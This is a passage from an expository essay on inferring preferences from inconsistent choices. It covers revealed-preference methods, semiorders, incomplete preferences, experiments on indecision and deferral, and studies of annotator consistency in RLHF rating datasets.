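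Sometimes a policy question has a clear answer even without a finer order. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov studied the default contribution rate in American workplace pensions. Workers act as if switching away from the default were very costly, although most explanations of this behaviour imply that the cost would seem small in other circumstances. Bernheim reports that counting this cost in full or mostly ignoring it made surprisingly little difference to the best default, because only workers who switch bear the cost, and they act as if it were much lower than it seems to those who stay.

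### Using how often each option wins

An economist could instead rank x above y whenever a person usually chooses x over y, ignoring the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel object that there is no neutral way to count. Anyone can split a circumstance into more variants, and counting circumstances may give a different answer from counting how often the person meets them. Someone with present bias would choose patiently on every day before a temptation arrives and impatiently only on the day itself. Counting days therefore favours patience, but counting her actual choices favours impatience if she makes most of them that day.

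They also object that a person may decide best in a rare circumstance. For example, she might usually misunderstand some information and grasp it only when someone presents it in an unusual way.

Apesteguia and Ballester use choice frequencies to select a complete order, with a measure they call the swaps index. As Bouacida and Martin describe it, the economist takes a candidate order and counts, for each observed choice, how many options on the menu rank above the chosen one. The economist then adds up these counts, giving more weight to choices that occur more often, and the best order is the one with the lowest total. If all the menus are pairs, the index counts the answers that the order contradicts, so it picks the same order as the Kemeny-minimising estimator.

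In the example with four menus, suppose each menu comes up once. The order abc has a total of 1, because the only choice against it is c from the pair a and c. Every other order has a total of at least 2. But if the pair a and c comes up three times and she picks c each time, the total for abc rises to 3, while cab stays at 2 and becomes the best order. As with the objection to majorities, the result depends on which decisions are common.

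Nishimura's "transitive core" does not depend on how often the person made each choice. It starts from every ranking that at least one choice supports, even if other choices contradict it. It keeps x above y only if every option that ranks above x also ranks above y, and x ranks above every option that y ranks above. In the four-menu example, no ranking passes this test. For instance, ranking a above b fails because the person once chose c over a but never chose c when b was available.

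In the kinds of data that Bouacida and Martin study, every ranking in the transitive core also belongs to the unambiguous choice relation, so the core does not always give a finer order. The core's advantage is that it can avoid cycles when the data don't cover every menu.

### Modelling the source of the conflict

Rubinstein and Salant return to the assumption that a person has one underlying preference. They model how circumstances distort that preference, then look for every preference that could have produced all the observed behaviour.

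In their main example, someone chooses from the options a, b and c, which always appear in alphabetical order. On Mondays his choices follow the order c, a, b, and on Fridays they follow a, c, b. They suggest that he is satisficing, which means he takes the first option that is good enough, or goes back and takes the best one if none is. His preference stays the same even when his standard changes from day to day.

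On Monday he passes over a and b and chooses c, so neither a nor b is good enough that day, and he must prefer c to both. When he has only a and b to choose from, he picks the better of the two unsatisfactory options, which is a. His preference order must therefore be c, a, b, from best to worst. His choice on Friday fits this order if his standard is lower that day, so that a and c are both good enough and he takes a because it comes first.

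Friday's choices alone would show that he prefers both a and c to b, but not which of a and c he prefers. The table compares this model's conclusions with the unambiguous choice relation.

| Data | Unambiguous choice relation | Satisficing model |
|---|---|---|
| Friday only | a above c, a above b, c above b | a above b, c above b |
| Friday and Monday | a above b, c above b | c above a, c above b, a above b |

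The same extra data make one order coarser and the other finer. As with a consistent labeller, new data can only narrow the set of candidate preferences, so the order on which they all agree never becomes coarser. If no candidate remains, the model doesn't fit the data. For example, a model in which he can't go back to earlier options and must take the last one when nothing is good enough doesn't fit Monday's choices. Under that model he would have to take b from the pair a and b, but he takes a.

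The inferred preference can also put two options in the opposite order from every ranking the person gives. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, he ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another, so b is above a both times. The model assumes that if he reverses two options by mistake, he also reverses the order of everything between them. They show that only two preferences could then have produced both rankings: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Both put a above b. If the first is right, he swapped the middle two options on one occasion and reversed the whole list on the other.

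How far to trust such a result depends on the evidence for the model. Bernheim imagines an economist who claims that a man prefers salad but never orders it because of habit. If no setting would ever break the habit, no choice could refute the claim, and the economist may have invented the preference. Rubinstein and Salant accept that an observer may have several plausible models. They suggest rejecting the models that don't fit the data and keeping every preference that fits one of the rest, which may leave the order only partially identified.

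### How precise the relations are in real data

Bouacida and Martin tested whether economists need such models to draw precise conclusions. They applied the unambiguous choice relation and the transitive core to two data sets. One came from a laboratory experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which 102 students chose a payment plan from every possible menu. The other covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households in the United States.

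For each menu, they counted the options with no other available option ranked above them. The relation gives a precise answer if only one option qualifies and no guidance if all of them do. They also calculated Selten's index, which is the share of choices that a theory predicts correctly minus the share of options that it allows. The table's precision figures cover only people who chose inconsistently.

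| Measure | Payment plans | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with inconsistent choices | 53% | 100% |
| Options remaining per menu, unambiguous choice relation | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options remaining per menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| Selten's index, unambiguous choice relation | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Selten's index, transitive core | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Highest possible value of the index | 0.58 | 0.96 |

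Both relations usually narrowed a menu to one or two options, even though every household in the grocery data had made inconsistent choices. Bouacida and Martin counted all the observed choices as welfare-relevant. Excluding some could only have increased precision.

The unambiguous choice relation never contradicts an observed choice, so its predictions can't fail on the data used to build it. On those data, the index measures only how few options the relation allows. Bouacida and Martin also found high predictive power for choices they had held back. Neither test shows whether the options the relation allows are the ones that would make people better off.

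A relation can also pick out one best option on a menu while leaving many pairs lower down unranked. An unranked pair reduces precision only if no other option on the menu ranks above either of its members. Precision therefore depends on how many pairs conflict and on whether those pairs involve options the person often chooses. Factors of this kind explained 99% of the differences between people in the precision of the unambiguous choice relation in the laboratory data, and 65% in the grocery data.

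The grocery data didn't include choices from every menu, so the unambiguous choice relation could contain cycles. It did for about 19% of households, while the transitive core never did. The precision may also depend on how often two options were available together. A single exception in later years would remove a ranking based on a few purchases, so a longer record of the same households could produce a coarser order.

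## Indifference, indecision and unsettled preferences

Most preference studies make the labeller pick one option from each pair, so they record a choice even when she has no preference. She may be indifferent because the options are equally good. One may be better, but by too little for her to notice. She may be unable to rank them because each has advantages that she can't weigh against the other's. Or she may have had no opinion until she was asked, and then formed one from whatever stood out.

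In each case, her repeated answers could split 50–50, or they could all favour the same option if she settles such questions by habit, for example by picking whichever comes first. The cases differ in whether other kinds of answers could ever rank the pair.

### Differences too small to notice

Consider a labeller for whom A is worth 0, B is worth 0.6 and C is worth 1.2, and who notices only differences above 1:

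| Pair | Difference in value | What she notices |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | No difference |
| B and C | 0.6 | No difference |
| A and C | 1.2 | C is better |

Her answers about A rank B and C, even though asking her to compare B and C directly a million times would not. C beats A, but B doesn't. If B were worth at least as much as C, it would also exceed A by more than 1, and she would notice. Similarly, C beats A but doesn't beat B, so B must be worth more than A. The three answers give the order C, B, A.

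Her "no difference" answers are not ties of the kind found in a complete order. If A tied with B and B tied with C, transitivity would make A tie with C. In 1956, Duncan Luce introduced the semiorder to describe preferences like hers:

x beats y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + 1

Here u is the value of an option, measured in units of the smallest difference she can notice. For a finite list of options, a set of strict preferences fits this rule exactly when no option beats itself and two conditions hold:

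- If w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x.
- If x beats y and y beats z, then every other option loses to x or beats z.

New options make the inferred order finer. An option worth between −0.4 and 0.2 separates C from B, because C beats it and B doesn't. If the researcher keeps adding options across a wide range of values, the answers eventually rank any two options of different value. The range must extend at least one unit beyond the pair in some direction. If all the options lie within one unit of each other, the labeller never notices a difference, so the researcher learns nothing about their order. Repeating a question about a near-tie would eventually settle it if the labeller made random errors, but only new options help if she has a sharp threshold.

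Dziewulski (2022), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, applies similar reasoning to a finite set of choices from any kinds of menus. In the model, a person chooses x when y is available only if

u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y)

where δ(y) is a threshold that can differ between options. The researcher must also know in advance that some options are noticeably better than others. Otherwise total indifference would fit any data.

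Suppose people notice differences of 10% or more in quantity, so 11 biscuits are noticeably better than 10. A shopper chooses a jar of honey over 11 biscuits. She would never choose 10 biscuits over 11, so she must value the honey more than 10 biscuits, but not necessarily more than 11. The next day she might choose 11 biscuits over a jar with 5% more honey. An exact utility maximiser who likes honey would not make both choices, but the model allows both because she may not notice the extra 5%.

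Dziewulski calls the ranking of honey above 10 biscuits a revealed strict preference. By the main theorem, a set of choices fits the model exactly when these strict preferences contain no cycle. The researcher can then estimate the person's underlying utility. The 2021 version of the paper shows that these estimates cannot be narrowed without excluding a preference that fits the data.

Letting the threshold vary makes the order coarser. In the example with A, B and C, the answers would still show that B and C are both better than A. But B could now be better than C if its advantages were unusually hard to notice. In many settings, the data also look the same whether a person misses small differences or sees them but finds switching to the better option too much trouble.

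### Options that a person can't rank

Suppose someone has two job offers, a teaching post (A) and a laboratory post (B). She can't say which is better, and she doesn't think they are equally good. The school then raises its salary offer by £500. She prefers the improved teaching post (A+) to A, but still can't rank it against B. If she had been exactly indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B, so this small-improvement test rules out exact indifference.

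The three answers don't rule out a threshold. Values of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+ would produce the same answers. If a threshold explains them, B lies between A and A+, and further comparisons could confirm this. But if she really can't rank the jobs, there is no hidden order to find.

Robert Aumann modelled this kind of incompleteness in 1962 with a set of utility functions instead of one. The person ranks one option above another only if every function gives it a higher value. For example, one function might give A, A+ and B values of 5, 6 and 9, and another might give them 9, 10 and 5. The person then ranks A+ above A but doesn't rank B against either. The functions resemble the candidates for a partially identified order, but more data can't reduce them to one, because the incompleteness is part of the person's preferences.

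Longer lists of options can rule out some kinds of threshold. If the school raises the salary a second time and she notices each raise, the best teaching offer is worth over 2 units more than the original. The laboratory post can't be within 1 unit of both offers, so if she still can't rank it against either, a constant threshold doesn't explain her answers. An unusually wide threshold for laboratory work might still explain them.

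To test this, the researcher could improve both jobs. Suppose the person choosing prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but can't rank A+ against B or B+ against A. This breaks the first semiorder condition, which must hold even if each option has its own threshold. Thresholds could then explain her answers only if they depended on the pair, such as a wide threshold for jobs of different kinds. But thresholds that vary freely between pairs can fit any strict preferences that contain no cycle, so the answers could never show whether a hidden complete order exists.

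| Why she has no strict preference | Her response to A+ and B | What new options can show about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are equally good | She prefers A+ | That they are interchangeable |
| The difference is too small to notice | She may still notice no difference | Which is better |
| She can't rank them | She may still be unable to rank them | That the gap in the order remains |
| She forms an opinion on the spot | It depends on what stands out | Different things, depending on how the researcher asks |

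Whether a person's preferences are complete also depends on what "preference" means. Following Mandler, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that psychological preferences are naturally taken to be incomplete, while preferences defined by choice are not. The job-seeker will eventually accept one of the offers, and an economist who defines preference by choice would record that choice as a ranking.

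### Alternatives to a forced choice

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can sometimes distinguish indecision from indifference. The job-seeker might accept either A or B if those were her only offers. If A+ were also available, she would never accept A, but she might still accept B. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would reject both in favour of A+. The usual consistency axiom in economics rules out accepting B but never A in this case, so Eliaz and Ok relax it. However, a labeller with a threshold could make the same choices as an undecided one.

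This method requires the researcher to know every option that a person would accept from a menu, but a single choice shows only one. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021), in *Inferential Choice Theory*, infer the others from repeated choices. They count an option as acceptable if the person chooses it at least λ times as often as the most popular option, where the researcher sets λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, an option in a pair is acceptable if the person chooses it at least a third of the time.

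Their method drops an option only if the data provide significant evidence that its rate is too low, so small samples leave many apparent ties. With an ordinary 5% test, an option that she chose 3 times out of 20 would stay, because a true rate of one-third would produce 3 or fewer choices about 6% of the time. If she chose it 30 times out of 200, the method would drop it. Repetition can therefore make the order finer, but λ still determines which uneven splits count as a preference. Balakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to older experiments in which 26 people had answered each pairwise question 20 times. Under some settings, the participants' choices looked less inconsistent than the original analysis had suggested.

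A researcher could also let people choose several options, pay a small bonus for each extra one, and give them one of their chosen options at random. Someone with a strict preference turns down the bonus if she values getting her favourite more. As the bonus shrinks, fewer people with strict preferences accept it. But someone who can't rank the options might accept it as readily as someone who is indifferent.

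*Identifying choice correspondences* reports an experiment in which subjects chose among four paid tasks and could pick more than one. The method identified every acceptable option on every menu for 18% of subjects, and gave upper and lower bounds for another 40%. Indifference was widespread. Complete, transitive preferences explained 40% of the observed choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences or just-noticeable differences explained no more. Allowing choices to depend on the menu raised the share to 96%.

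Subjects in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) could also pick several items from a menu. The experimenter later drew one menu at random and asked for a final choice. Subjects lost part of their payment if they then wanted an item they hadn't picked the first time. This gave people with unsettled preferences a reason to pick more than one item.

Letting people defer a choice can help distinguish indecision from indifference. An indifferent person has no reason to pay even a small fee to avoid choosing, whereas someone who can't rank the options might. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), many subjects departed from standard rationality mainly by deferring, and for most of them, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behaviour better. In that model, a person chooses when one option is best and defers otherwise.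 Deferral isn't conclusive evidence of indecision, since people may also defer because none of the options is good enough.

### How often people say they can't choose

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, gave more than 1,300 people an incentive to admit when they couldn't rank two options. Subjects compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Subjects could rank the bets, say they were indifferent or say they didn't know. The experimenters used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, then paid them according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they hadn't seen. Guessing could distort the estimate, so subjects had a reason to say they didn't know when they couldn't rank two bets.

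In Nielsen and Rigotti's main sample, 39% of subjects said at least once that they couldn't rank two bets, but this happened in only about 3% of all comparisons. Even among the subjects who ever said it, the rate was about 7%. With more complex and ambiguous options, the share of subjects who said it at least once rose to 76%.

Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of the subjects' inability to rank bets. Among subjects who were sure of their estimate of the odds, 36% reported being unable to rank some bets, compared with 43% of those who weren't sure. The overall share was the same when the experimenters stated the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mainly unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

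Subjects took longest when they couldn't rank two bets, and the payments in these bets tended to be relatively far apart. This suggests that subjects weren't simply failing to notice small differences, although bets with very different payments can still be close in value.

The same subjects violated transitivity far more often when they answered the questions with a forced choice, and the pairs they had marked as ties or unrankable explained about a third of the violations. In addition, 95% of subjects stated a strict preference in one version and chose the opposite in the other at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as incompleteness that people don't report or aren't aware of.

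The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who answered 40 questions twice, with a 7% chance of accidentally reversing each answer, would have about a 95% chance of at least one reversal. Reversals were most common on the questions that other subjects said they couldn't answer, which is more informative, but near-ties could produce this pattern too. For simple bets, Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well. Chatbot replies are more complex, so annotators may more often be unable to rank them.

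### Answers that change with time or wording

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions.

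On average, participants gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They saw each repeated comparison six to ten times, so someone flipping a coin would have given their less common answer 34% to 38% of the time. Most answers were therefore much more stable than guesses. They were most stable when nearly all the features favoured the same patient, and less stable when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

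People don't seem to change their answers because they are rushing. In the three most controversial scenarios in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people took longer on average when their answer differed from their usual choice. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower responses were associated with less stable answers. Both findings are consistent with people finding the comparisons difficult, but slow answers alone don't show whether two patients were nearly tied or impossible to rank.

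Some participants also seemed to change how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and these models' predictions agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions, while others changed in no clear direction. For participants whose answers and models were both unstable, the error in predicting their choices rose over time.

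If a labeller has changed her mind, combining all her answers may produce an order that she never held. Using only her latest answers would avoid this, but if she was tired in the final session, it would give those answers too much weight. The choices don't show whether a change came from reflection or fatigue.

How a researcher asks a question can also affect the answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment by Tversky and colleagues in which 48% of 104 people chose option x when asked directly. A different group of 170 people used a matching procedure, adjusting one feature until the two options were equally good. Their answers favoured x only 12% of the time. More answers of either kind wouldn't show which percentage, if either, reflects a settled preference.

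### Are annotators' ratings genuine preferences?

Surveys have long recorded answers from people who have no opinion on the question. Psychologists call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine annotators' answers. They analysed 0-to-100 ratings of chatbot replies in the PRISM data set and of how harmful prompts were in PluriHarms.

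An annotator counted as inconsistent if she rated similar items at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, this happened in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In a robustness check with the same similarity cut-off but a larger pool, it happened in 55% of 43,933 pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

In PluriHarms, the rate was 36% of 673 observations, all from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of these pairs, so annotators had good reason to rate them differently. The other three pairs give better evidence because their prompts made the same request in different words. For these pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the reworded version.

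Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences formed on the spot, mainly by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable view about the content. These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the cases were selected for their inconsistent scores.

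Their main measure of an annotator's inconsistency compares two variances:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within a theme / expected variance in random groups of her ratings

The themes are types of harm, such as self-harm or privacy. A ratio of 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random group of prompts of the same size. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, so their ratings had some structure. A consistent annotator can still have a high ratio, because prompts on the same theme can range from harmless to very dangerous, and an annotator who distinguishes them carefully will give them very different ratings.

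Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some close verdicts. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

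The study shows that some ratings depend on wording or change for no apparent reason. It provides less evidence about pairwise comparisons, which it didn't analyse. An annotator who rates two replies 60 and 40 on Monday and 80 and 60 on Friday has raised both ratings by 20 points but would choose the same reply on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with unfamiliar questions and questions about values.

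They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, so that every annotator sees at least 15 to 20 items twice. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Fifteen to 20 repeats should be enough to identify someone who answers at random, since she would contradict herself about half the time, but they give only a rough estimate for anyone else. With 20 repeats, the standard error for an annotator who changes 15% of her answers is about eight percentage points, so the developer couldn't reliably tell her from someone who changes 5% or 25%.
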